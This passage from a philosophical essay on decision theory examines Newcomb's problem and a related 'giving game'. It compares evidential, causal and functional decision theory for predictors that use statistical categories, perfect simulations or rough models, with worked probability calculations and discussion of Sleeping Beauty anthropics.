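Alternatively, she may know her group but have little idea what its members do. Her own choice is then some evidence of what they do. Neal calculates the effect for two groups and a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70%, assuming the participant initially considers every share of one-boxers in each group equally likely.

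| Her group's share of the population | Her probability that the forecast is right | d |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.717 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.660 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.631 | 0.26 |

The overall accuracy mostly reflects the predictor's accuracy on the larger group, so someone in the smaller group should rely on it less. This hardly matters with Newcomb's stakes, because d needs to exceed only 0.001, but it matters a lot in the giving game. If Ben forecasts Ann's choice this way and pays when he expects her to pay, she has an evidential reason to pay if her group contains half the population, but not if it contains 40%.

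Private knowledge can weaken the evidence further. A participant may have developed a headache while deliberating, or read Nozick's original paper, and wonder whether people like that choose differently. In one of Neal's calculations, a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of participants share lowers her probability of a correct forecast from 0.70 to 0.56, so d is 0.12. Neal proves that her probability stays at the predictor's full accuracy if, as far as she knows, nothing distinguishes her categories from the others. Real people know many things that set them apart, and Neal accepts that this is the greatest threat to his scenario. The predictor can reduce the threat by keeping his categories secret. Neal needs only a case that we can easily imagine, and he has one when a million dollars is at stake. With the giving game's stakes, the participant has to be ignorant of much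 more.

### One forecast for everyone

Neal then simplifies the problem by removing individual forecasts. In his *impersonal* version, the predictor estimates the share q of the population who take one box. If q is more than half, he puts the million in everyone's opaque box; otherwise he leaves them all empty. Participants learn that q is either R or 1 − R, for example 80% or 20%, but not which.

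Suppose a participant considers the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as typical, so that her probability of taking one box is R if q = R, and 1 − R if q = 1 − R. By Bayes' rule, if she takes one box, the probability that most people do the same is

P(q = R | one box) = ½R / (½R + ½(1 − R)) = R.

If she takes both boxes, the same calculation gives probability R that most people take both. So she should expect the forecast to match her choice with probability R, whichever choice she makes, which gives d = 2R − 1. This result depends on both assumptions. With R = 0.8, d is 0.6, but if she is already 90% sure that most people take one box, d falls to 0.28. Neal therefore recommends using a population whose habits nobody has studied, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup last week.

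With R = 0.8 and even odds, a follower of EDT values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. Yet these are the only possible results:

| | Each one-boxer gets | Each two-boxer gets |
|---|---|---|
| **80% take one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **20% take one box** | $0 | $1,000 |

Everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers in both rows. One-boxers and two-boxers are always in the same row, but each takes her own choice as a sign of which row that is, so a one-boxer expects the top row and riches, while a two-boxer expects the bottom row and poverty. In the equivalent giving game, Ben pays everybody if most people pay, and nobody otherwise. With R = 0.8, a follower of EDT values paying at 0.8 more than keeping, but every payer ends up with 1 less than every keeper.

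### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In the standard problem, one-boxers win more, and they ask why two-boxers aren't rich if taking both boxes is so clever. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. The argument is that anyone can tell in advance that acts conforming to EDT have the better average return.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that the million is either already in the box or not, so the chooser has no choice between taking it and leaving it. Schwarz, commenting on Ahmed's book in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, points out that a one-boxer who won the million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who won $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one. The one-boxer is richer because she had better options. Similarly, first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying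 a first-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

Prediction from categories makes this reply easy to check. These are the average winnings in the two-group example, with the predictor's accuracy at 77%:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone together | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers do better in the totals even though two-boxers do better within each group, because most one-boxers belong to the small group. The same kind of reversal occurred with payers and keepers. The impersonal problem has only one group, so the one-boxers' advantage disappears there.

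A one-boxer can accept all this. In the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose well because taking one box had the higher expected value.

Schwarz tests the argument on a bet devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, you learn from a perfect predictor whether your bet will win. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Followers of EDT therefore always back the Red Sox and lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT back the Yankees and gain 70 cents.

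Ahmed answers that a return is "foreseeable" only if the agent can foresee it from what she knows when she chooses. Someone who knows that her bet will win can foresee a better return from betting on the Red Sox. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* similarly defends EDT against a case by Ian Wells in which followers of EDT supposedly end up poorer despite having the same opportunities. The paper distinguishes four decision problems that the case could describe and finds that followers of EDT do at least as well in each.

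Schwarz objects that Ahmed's standard already favours EDT. Averages are useful only for comparing people who face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about which choices are the same. Ahmed groups choosers by what they know, while Schwarz groups them by the facts they cannot control, including what is in the box. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his grouping and thinks Ahmed has none either. That seems right, since the table above contains both comparisons.

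### A lesion that changes how people decide

Neal's own case for taking both boxes relies more on causes than on winnings. If the adults of Toronto faced an impersonal Newcomb problem, a participant's choice might be connected with other Torontonians' choices through the climate, shared genes, or a book that many of them bought at the same shop. She doesn't know which of these matter, or in which direction. Her act is evidence about what is in the box only because she is uncertain about such common causes, and it changes none of them. Neal argues that if she knew them all, she would see that taking both boxes was better, and since this is true whatever they are, she should take both now.

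Neal supports this with the smoking lesion problem. Almost everyone agrees that Susan, who faces the choice, should smoke, but followers of EDT can reach the same answer through the tickle defence. He therefore returns to his story of a lesion that leads people to smoke only by changing their decision rule. He adds a randomised trial of smoking that found no difference in cancer rates. People with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends, and smoke. Since everyone wants to smoke, Susan can't infer from her craving whether she has the lesion, and she learns about it only by deciding. EDT now seems to imply that she should abstain.

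Neal thinks that she should still smoke, and compares her choice to a more ordinary case. Suppose you notice that people who make decisions you consider sensible get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, perhaps because a gene affects both. Would you try to avoid cancer by making a foolish decision? Eells would reject this example because he assumed that a common cause cannot affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people who try to be rational still make mistakes about decision theory, sometimes for decades.

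The comparison is persuasive but doesn't settle the matter. The agreement that Susan should smoke comes from the original story, where EDT and CDT can give the same advice. Once the craving reveals nothing, Neal can no longer count on followers of EDT to share his judgement, and he allows that some might abstain. He has shown that they face an awkward choice between abstaining because of a lesion that abstaining cannot remove and explaining why Susan may ignore the evidence when a Newcomb participant may not.

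### Paying to learn the cause

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, also argues from the way the predictor works. In his story, as Neal retells it, the predictor checks which variant of a gene you have, one inclining people to take one box and the other to take both, and fills the opaque box accordingly. You can take a genetic test before choosing. Whichever variant it shows, you will then know what is in the opaque box, and you should take both boxes. You know this before the test, so Pollock concludes that you should take both boxes without it, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, describes a similar argument about a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw.

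Neal applies the test to the lesion that changes people's decision rule. He thinks EDT would have Susan pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result, and he finds this clearly irrational.

In Newcomb's problem, whether a follower of EDT would take the test depends on what she already believes about her gene. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and asking for the test is no evidence about her gene. If she considers the two variants equally likely, taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000 to her, while taking one box untested is worth $900,000. She would refuse the test even if it were free. But if she is practically certain that she will take one box, she already gives the million a 90% chance. Taking the test and then both boxes is then worth $901,000, so she would pay $500 for the test. Both choices look odd, because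 she refuses free information in the first case and pays in the second for information that will lead her to take both boxes whatever it is.

Ahmed answers that the chooser faces different problems before and after the test, because after it her act is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. So it can be rational to take one box before the test and both boxes after it. Anyone who objects that the test changes nothing important, because it doesn't change the effects of her act, is assuming that only effects matter, which a follower of EDT denies.

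The disagreement is about how to restrict a principle that Shafir and Tversky invoke and Neal accepts. The principle says that if you would prefer one act to another in every possible state of the world, you should prefer it when you don't know the state. Without some restriction, a student could reason that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, that an evening at the cinema is more pleasant than revising in both cases, and that she should therefore go to the cinema. This reasoning fails because revising affects whether she passes. Followers of CDT apply the principle only to states that the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the opaque box. Followers of EDT apply it only to states about which the act gives no evidence, which excludes the contents of the box until after the test. Both restrictions give the right answer about the exam.

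Pollock's argument therefore works only for someone who already accepts the causal restriction. Ahmed's answer shows that the argument is not a proof, but it gives no reason to take one box. For that he relies on the one-boxers' higher average winnings, which depend on his own way of grouping choosers. Neal suspects that people are drawn to one box because a realistic case has too many causes to picture. His example is a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps bowling scores, any of which the predictor might be using. This may well explain why some people take one box, but it cannot show that they are wrong, since Ahmed takes one box even after considering the single-gene story, where the cause is easy to picture.

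It is unclear what followers of FDT should do here. The predictor has only a table of categories and does not represent the participant's decision procedure, so his forecast does not seem to depend on that procedure's output. Neal points out that if FDT's followers therefore take both boxes, they will end up poorer on average than one-boxers. Defenders of FDT make the same complaint about CDT. They could instead argue that earlier participants used the same procedure, so its output also affected the predictor's records. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". It would require the people in the records to have reasoned the same way as the participant, but the predictor knows only which boxes they took.

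## A predictor who sometimes runs a copy of you

Neal thinks no table of categories could give a predictor very high accuracy, such as 99.99%. The predictor would need something like the replica Lewis imagined, because some people's choices depend on whether an old memory happens to come back to them or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such choices, the predictor would have to measure the participant's brain in great detail and run her deliberation on a computer, along with a model of the room she is in.

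A simulation that good might have its own thoughts and experiences. The simulated participant would then think she was the real one, so the real participant couldn't be sure she wasn't simulated. If she is simulated, her choice affects the contents of the box in the ordinary way, because the predictor waits to see what she does before filling it.

### Why a follower of CDT might take one box

Neal published this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), about twenty years after the journal *Mind* rejected his earlier paper on the idea. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had independently reached the same conclusion in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005).

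Aaronson also explains why the predictor would need such a detailed copy. He imagines a participant whose mind wanders to a summer camp. The participant counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" (a counsellor) and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Anyone who could reliably predict that choice could predict almost anything else about him. Aaronson calls such predictions "you-complete", by analogy with problems that computer scientists call complete because they are as hard as any other in their class. He then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, which makes a perfect simulation of you another instance of you. Neal relies instead on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

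Suppose the predictor always runs one perfect simulation, and the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, it puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Assuming that she wants the real participant to be rich in either case, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

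Taking both boxes no longer dominates, since it is the better act only if the participant is real rather than simulated. A follower of CDT should therefore take one box. Appealing to a friend who can see into the opaque box is also no longer a good argument for taking both. Neal points out that the friend may not exist where the participant is, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise her to take one box.

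Followers of EDT agree, but for them Neal calculates that taking one box is worth $999,000 × R more than taking both, where R is the probability that the other instance makes the same choice. With R = 1, this is twice the CDT figure, because a follower of CDT counts only what her own choice brings about, while a follower of EDT also counts the other instance's choice, which she expects to match hers. With R = 1/2, the EDT follower's choice is no evidence about the other instance's, and the two figures are equal.

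The argument also differs from FDT, under which the chooser determines both the prediction and the act at once. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a chooser who may be simulated can influence either the prediction or the real act, but never both.

Unlike the evidence from a table of categories, this reason to take one box still holds if the participant knows everything about her inclinations and how the predictor works, as long as she doesn't know which of the two instances she is.

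### A simulation on the toss of a coin

Cooper and colleagues apply the argument to a predictor who is 75% accurate. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the participant perfectly and fills the box only if the simulated participant takes one box. He is therefore right half the time after heads and always right after tails. Judged in advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for a policy of taking one box and $251,000 for a policy of taking both.

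For CDT we also need the probability that the participant is simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate it. The problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle that Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes and doesn't know the day, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

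*Halfers*, including Lewis, answer 1/2. Beauty knew all along that she would wake up at least once, so they hold that waking tells her nothing new about the coin. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experiment took place many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. In the 75% Newcomb problem, tails means that there are two choosers instead of two awakenings:

| | Heads, and she is real | Tails, and she is real | Tails, and she is simulated |
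|---|---|---|---|
| **Thirding** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Halfing** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The participant's probability of being simulated is therefore 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halfing. For a follower of CDT, taking one box is better by about $332,667 in the first case and $249,250 in the second. With so much money in the opaque box, the disagreement doesn't affect what she should do.

Neal (2006) argues for thirding. Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2, the bet looks bad and she refuses. But if she always accepts, she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. If she thinks heads has probability 1/3, the bet looks good each time she wakes.

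Neal also considers what happens if the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. If her probability for heads was 1/2 before, Bayes' rule raises it to 2/3. He finds this absurd, since she is now like anyone else guessing the result of a fair coin toss. Some halfers, such as Nick Bostrom, reply that her probability should still be 1/2.

Neal also gets 1/3 from a story without memory loss. A sailor visits two women in different ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one or both. If the coin lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook. You are his child, and you have never seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have a child after tails but had only a 1/2 chance after heads, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3.

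The betting argument holds only if Beauty considers just the bet in front of her. A halfer who follows EDT takes accepting now as a sign that she accepts at every awakening. She expects to win $4 with probability 1/2 and lose $3 with probability 1/2, so she accepts too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies decision problems of this sort, and one of its two solution concepts pairs EDT with a form of halfing. Which probability leads to good decisions therefore depends on the decision theory used with it.

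### The threshold in the giving game

The difference between thirding and halfing matters in the giving game because the stakes are smaller. Suppose that with probability s Ben runs a perfect simulation of Ann and does whatever the simulated Ann does, and that otherwise he ignores her. As with the simulation that worked only part of the time, d equals s, so a follower of EDT pays when s exceeds 1/3.

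A follower of CDT thinks about where she might be. If Ann is real, paying costs her 1. If she is simulated, paying makes Ben give the real Ann 3. In 100 games there are 100 real Anns and, on average, 100s simulated ones, so under thirding she is simulated with probability s/(1 + s). The net effect of paying is

3 × s/(1 + s) − 1 × 1/(1 + s) = (3s − 1)/(1 + s),

which is positive when s exceeds 1/3. For other stakes the threshold is c/b, just as it is for EDT.

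Under halfing, the probability that Ben runs a simulation stays at s, and Ann splits it equally between being real and being simulated, so she is simulated with probability s/2. The net effect of paying is 3s/2 − (1 − s/2) = 2s − 1, so she pays only when s exceeds 1/2. In general, the threshold is 2c/(b + c).

| s | Advantage of paying under EDT | Under CDT with thirding | Under CDT with halfing |
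|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The EDT column also shows Ann's average gain per game from always paying. When s is between 1/3 and 1/2, a CDT follower who uses halfing keeps her money, even though always paying would make her richer.

Combining EDT with thirding leads to the opposite mistake. If s = 0.25, thirding raises the probability that Ben ran a simulation to 0.4, since there are two Anns whenever he does. Under EDT, Ann expects both Anns to act alike, so she calculates that paying gains her 2 with probability 0.4 and loses her 1 with probability 0.6, an expected gain of 0.2. In fact, a policy of paying loses her 0.25 per game on average. She has counted the simulation twice, once in judging how likely it is and again in treating her act as evidence about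 the other Ann. As a result, she pays whenever s exceeds 1/5.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

So far Ben has run at most one simulation, and Ann has had no reason to randomize her choice. Aaronson makes the same point about randomizing in Newcomb's problem. If the chooser takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, her expected winnings are $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1.

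Neal shows that this changes if the predictor runs several simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose he runs three, and the real participant and all the simulated ones take one box with probability p, each using her own random device. At least two of the three simulated participants take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real participant's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). They peak at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. If only one simulated participant takes both boxes, the majority doesn't change, so the real participant can occasionally take the extra $1,000 at very little risk. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but Neal uses it to reject the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must make a single choice.

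The gain is easier to see with the giving game's stakes. If Ben simulates Ann three times and goes by the majority result, she does best by paying about 94% of the time. This earns her 2.03 on average, compared with 2 if she always pays.

Ann would agree with this policy while playing. She thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is real and a 3/4 chance that she is one of the simulated Anns. A simulated Ann's choice matters only if the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The net effect of paying is

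(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 3 − 1/4.

This is 0 when p is about 0.94. Keeping looks better if she is inclined to pay more often than that, and paying looks better if she is inclined to pay slightly less often.

However, a follower of CDT might never get there. If Ann expects every instance of herself to keep, she also expects the vote to be three to none, and one simulated payer can't change the outcome. She and all the others therefore keep, and she gets nothing from Ben. This policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that someone who expects to follow it sees no reason to do otherwise. So an argument that starts from perfect simulation can still end in mutual defection, even when Ann knows that every version of her would be better off if they all paid.

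### Twins who do not simulate each other

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the argument extends to cases where nobody runs a simulation. Their main example is a pair of identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each must either cooperate with the other or testify against her. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, and between the choices she takes a drug that makes her forget the first. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each twin starts with a payoff of 2, and cooperating lowers a twin's own payoff by 2 and raises her sister's by 3.

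The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. Dorothea believes that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Cooper and colleagues call F the *dependence function*. For a perfect copy, it would be F(p) = p. In the twins' case, the connection comes entirely from their similarity. Yet Theodora would behave exactly the same way if, each time she had to choose, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

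Dorothea can therefore reason as though this were what happened. With three simulations on each of two occasions, there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under thirding, her probability of being the real one is 1/7. She does best on average by cooperating with probability 0.88, and CDT with thirding endorses that policy. But it also endorses two others:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her average payoff | Ratifiable under CDT with thirding |
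|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst thing she can do. It is still ratifiable because the expected gains and losses from cooperating are equal at that probability, so she has no reason to prefer either act.

### What the theorems prove

The general result of Cooper and colleagues explains this pattern. They prove that a policy is ratifiable exactly when the average payoff does not slope upward from it in the direction of any available act. The best policy always meets this condition, so CDT is compatible with it. A policy at a local minimum of the average payoff can also meet it, because the slope there is zero. The theorems therefore show that a follower of CDT can choose the best policy without contradicting herself, but they don't show that she will.

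How literally one can take the simulations depends on the shape of F. With two possible acts, a finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if F is constantly 0 or 1, or if it is a polynomial that reaches 0 or 1 only when p is 0 or 1. F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes someone who is certain to cooperate when Dorothea tosses a fair coin and certain to defect when she is certain to defect. Any fixed number of simulated coin-tossers will sometimes all defect by chance, and they then look just like simulations of a Dorothea who always defects.

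If F is continuous but no finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly, enough simulations can still approximate it as closely as one likes. Cooper and colleagues prove that, as the approximations improve, some of the policies that CDT with thirding endorses in them approach the best policies. In a second version of the twins' story, F contains a square root, and the best policy is always to cooperate. With enough simulations, CDT with thirding endorses only that policy.

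They also propose a rule that doesn't use simulations, called *generalised generalised thirding*. It applies whenever F is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has a definite slope everywhere. Dorothea's probability of being at one of Theodora's choices depends on how strongly that choice responds to small changes in her own policy. In the second version, one way of applying the rule gives her a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being at one of Theodora's two choices.

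The approach can fail when F jumps. For example, Ben might pay only if Ann is certain to pay, and keep otherwise. No fixed number of simulations could reproduce this rule, because if Ann paid 99.9999% of the time, she would almost always look certain to pay. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy. They call a rule reasonable if it always gives some probability to being an exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. They also show that their results can fail if the random devices used at different moments are connected.

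A more serious difficulty for the philosophical argument is that the mathematics works whatever connects the two agents. Suppose Ben forecasts Ann's choice from a table of categories, is 70% accurate for both acts, and follows his forecast. Then d = 0.4 and F(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. The simplest application of the rule gives Ann a probability of 2/7 of being "in" Ben's forecast, and a follower of CDT pays. But Ben has only looked up percentages, and nothing in his table deliberates about whether to pay. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as she does, even a prediction in someone else's mind. That reason is hard to extend to a table that is wrong about her choice 30% of the time.

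Cooper and colleagues also have to relax the usual restriction on where an agent might be. Normally she considers only places where she would see what she sees now. But if the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down and see that she isn't Theodora. Under CDT she should then defect, although the colour of her shoes makes no difference to how alike the twins think. To avoid this result, Cooper and colleagues let her assign some probability to being in places where she would see something different. She then gives probability to possibilities she can rule out, and a follower of CDT might reasonably ask why she should do so.

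### Whether the simulated agent would care

Even with a perfect simulation, the argument assumes that a simulated Ann wants the real Ann to have the money. The simulated Ann cannot spend it herself, and Ben will presumably switch her off once she has decided. In his 2006 paper, Neal addresses this by supposing that she has sympathy for the real participant, or that she meant to give the money to a good cause all along. Aaronson, answering a reader, says he assumes the goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

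If nothing a participant does as a simulation matters to her, the argument fails, because she should then decide as though she were real. Neal accepts that followers of CDT would then go back to taking both boxes, and that followers of EDT would take one box for the usual reason.

Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated participant has almost the same thoughts as the real one and never knows that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that a person can coherently care about herself but not about people who closely resemble her, since who she is changes from minute to minute. If she cared only about her present self, she would have no reason to care about her own future either.

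This makes sympathy plausible, but a little sympathy isn't enough in the giving game. Suppose a simulated Ann cares only a fraction w as much about the real Ann's money as the real Ann does. Under thirding, a follower of CDT then pays when s exceeds 1/(3w). If w is one half, s has to exceed 2/3, and if w is less than one third, even certain simulation isn't enough. In Newcomb's problem with a simulation that is certain to run, any w above 0.001 is enough.

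The appeal to a good cause also works less well here. If Ann valued money equally wherever it went, she would pay even without a simulation, because paying turns 1 into 3. For the appeal to work, her cause would have to benefit from her money but not from Ben's.

### Whether there is anyone in the simulation

Nobody knows whether a simulation of a human could be good enough to create this uncertainty. Neal points out that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, since nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A less exact copy might still be conscious if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain. He suspects that such a copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would often choose differently from the original. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to copy exactly.

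One of Aaronson's readers objected that a predictor may not need anything so elaborate, because she has to forecast only which box someone picks, and that may involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that a person can base the choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor must be able to reproduce whatever the choice might depend on. Another reader replied that people's powers of computation are limited, so they can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then settled for the weaker requirement that the predictor create another instance of the chooser at least at the moment of choosing.

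Neal's candy-bar story supports even this only for someone whose choice is that sensitive. A person who has taken one box every time she has thought about the problem may be easy to predict without a detailed copy. If the predictor runs no simulation, or only an unconscious "zombie", Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes.

Ann may be unsure whether Ben's simulation has a point of view that she could mistake for her own. Suppose she assigns probability v to the possibility that it does. If she follows CDT and accepts thirding, she pays when s × v exceeds 1/3. She still pays if s = 0.9 and v = 0.5, but if v is below 1/3, she keeps her money however often Ben runs the simulation.

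The implications of an imperfect record therefore depend on where the errors come from. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that a person couldn't distinguish from herself but that was right only 70% of the time. He suggests that the errors might come from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an excellent simulation. In Cooper and colleagues' version, the errors come from a coin, and the simulation is perfect whenever it runs. In the giving game, the simulation that worked 40% of the time was right 70% of the time. If it is a perfect copy of Ann whenever it works, she might be the simulated one, and under CDT with thirding she should pay. If Ben instead reaches the same 70% with a model that leaves out most of her thinking, d is still 0.4, but she can probably be sure that she is real, and then under CDT she should keep.

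## A predictor whose model of you lies between a statistic and a copy

Most of what people know about each other's choices comes from a rough idea of how the other person thinks, rather than from a table of percentages or a copy of that person. Four hypothetical versions of Ben each forecast Ann's choice in the giving game and pay if they expect her to pay. Each version is right about 80% of payers and 80% of keepers.

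| Ben's method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Table | He looks up how often people in Ann's group pay. Ann doesn't know which group she is in. |
| Sketch | He knows some of the considerations that usually move Ann and guesses how she will weigh them. |
| Early stop | He runs a program that reproduces Ann's reasoning exactly, but only up to her first inclination, which she goes on to overturn one time in five. |
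| Copy | He runs a perfect simulation of Ann 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. |

As long as Ann knows nothing that reveals the forecast, d is 0.6 in every row. If she follows EDT, she therefore values paying 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 more than keeping, whichever Ben she faces. If she follows CDT, she keeps against the table but may pay against the copy, because she might be the simulated Ann. If she follows FDT, she also distinguishes the table from the copy, for a different reason, but it is hard to say what she should do about the two methods in between.

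### Computing the same function

The connection that matters in FDT is subjunctive dependence, which requires two systems to compute the same function. Two working calculators do this when both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the systems don't need to share a design or a history, since humans and aliens might have discovered arithmetic separately. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

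An agent who follows FDT imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and changes only what depends on that output. Against the table, Ann imagines paying while her group, and so Ben's forecast, stays the same, so she keeps. Against the copy, she imagines the simulated Ann paying too. Ben pays with probability 0.8 if she pays and 0.2 if she keeps, so paying is better by 0.8.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a Newcomb predictor who is right 99% of the time as a perfect model with random noise added. A simplified model of you is different, because its mistakes come from what it leaves out.

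The calculation also needs a diagram of what depends on what. With the same percentages, paying is better by 0.8 if the diagram has an arrow from Ann's procedure to Ben's forecast, and keeping is better by 1 if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for inferring these arrows from evidence, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

Levinstein and Soares leave the same gap in a later paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They describe a psychological twin who runs "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm, but then say that the agent controls the twin's algorithm because the two algorithms are the same. They acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

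### When the functions are only similar

Suppose the calculator in Tokyo gives wrong answers for sums above a million. It still agrees with the one in Paris about 6288 + 1048, so whether the two compute the same function depends on which sums they have to agree on. If they have to agree on every sum, they compute different functions, and by that standard Ann would have no influence over a model of her that was wrong about a single situation she will never face. If they have to agree only on the sum in question, they compute the same function, but then so do Ann and a parrot that always says "pay" whenever Ann pays. A useful standard has to lie somewhere between these two, and the definition does not supply one.

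The early stop raises another difficulty, because Ben's program exactly matches one part of Ann's procedure. If she imagines having a different first inclination, his forecast changes with certainty. An inclination to pay is worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 to her, since Ben then pays and she follows through 80% of the time. An inclination to keep is worth −0.2. But if she holds the inclination fixed and imagines a different final decision, Ben's forecast stays the same, and keeping is better by 1. Ann would therefore do best to be inclined to pay at first and then decide to keep. FDT's advice depends on whether her inclination or her final decision counts as her decision. EDT has a similar problem, because once Ann notices her inclination, her act gives no further evidence about Ben's forecast, and d falls from 0.6 to 0.

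Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks more generally whether we can imagine FDT recommending a different act in one problem while holding fixed what it recommends in another. If we can't, he says, followers of FDT will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. This question is unavoidable with a rough model. A model of Ann that leaves out the letter she read this morning is solving a slightly different problem from hers, so whether she has any influence over its output depends on whether the imagined change extends to the model's problem.

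It is also unclear how to imagine such a change, because what a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If Ann's procedure outputs "keep", imagining that it outputs "pay" is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT requires a theory of counterpossibles and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. Schwarz worries that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so that Ben's model might equally well output "pay", "keep" or both.

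Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast of her act would change if her procedure gave a different output. This reply is most convincing for an exact copy, whose output would obviously change too, and helps little when the predictor has only a rough model of her.

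Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which involves no impossibility. This supposition would suit rough models better, because Ben's sketch would probably have been different if Ann had been a different kind of person. But it would also extend her influence to predictions that involve none of her reasoning. A predictor might paint the transparent box green because he knows green is the chooser's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind. If she had been the kind of person who doesn't care about colours, he would have predicted something else.

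### The objection from discontinuity

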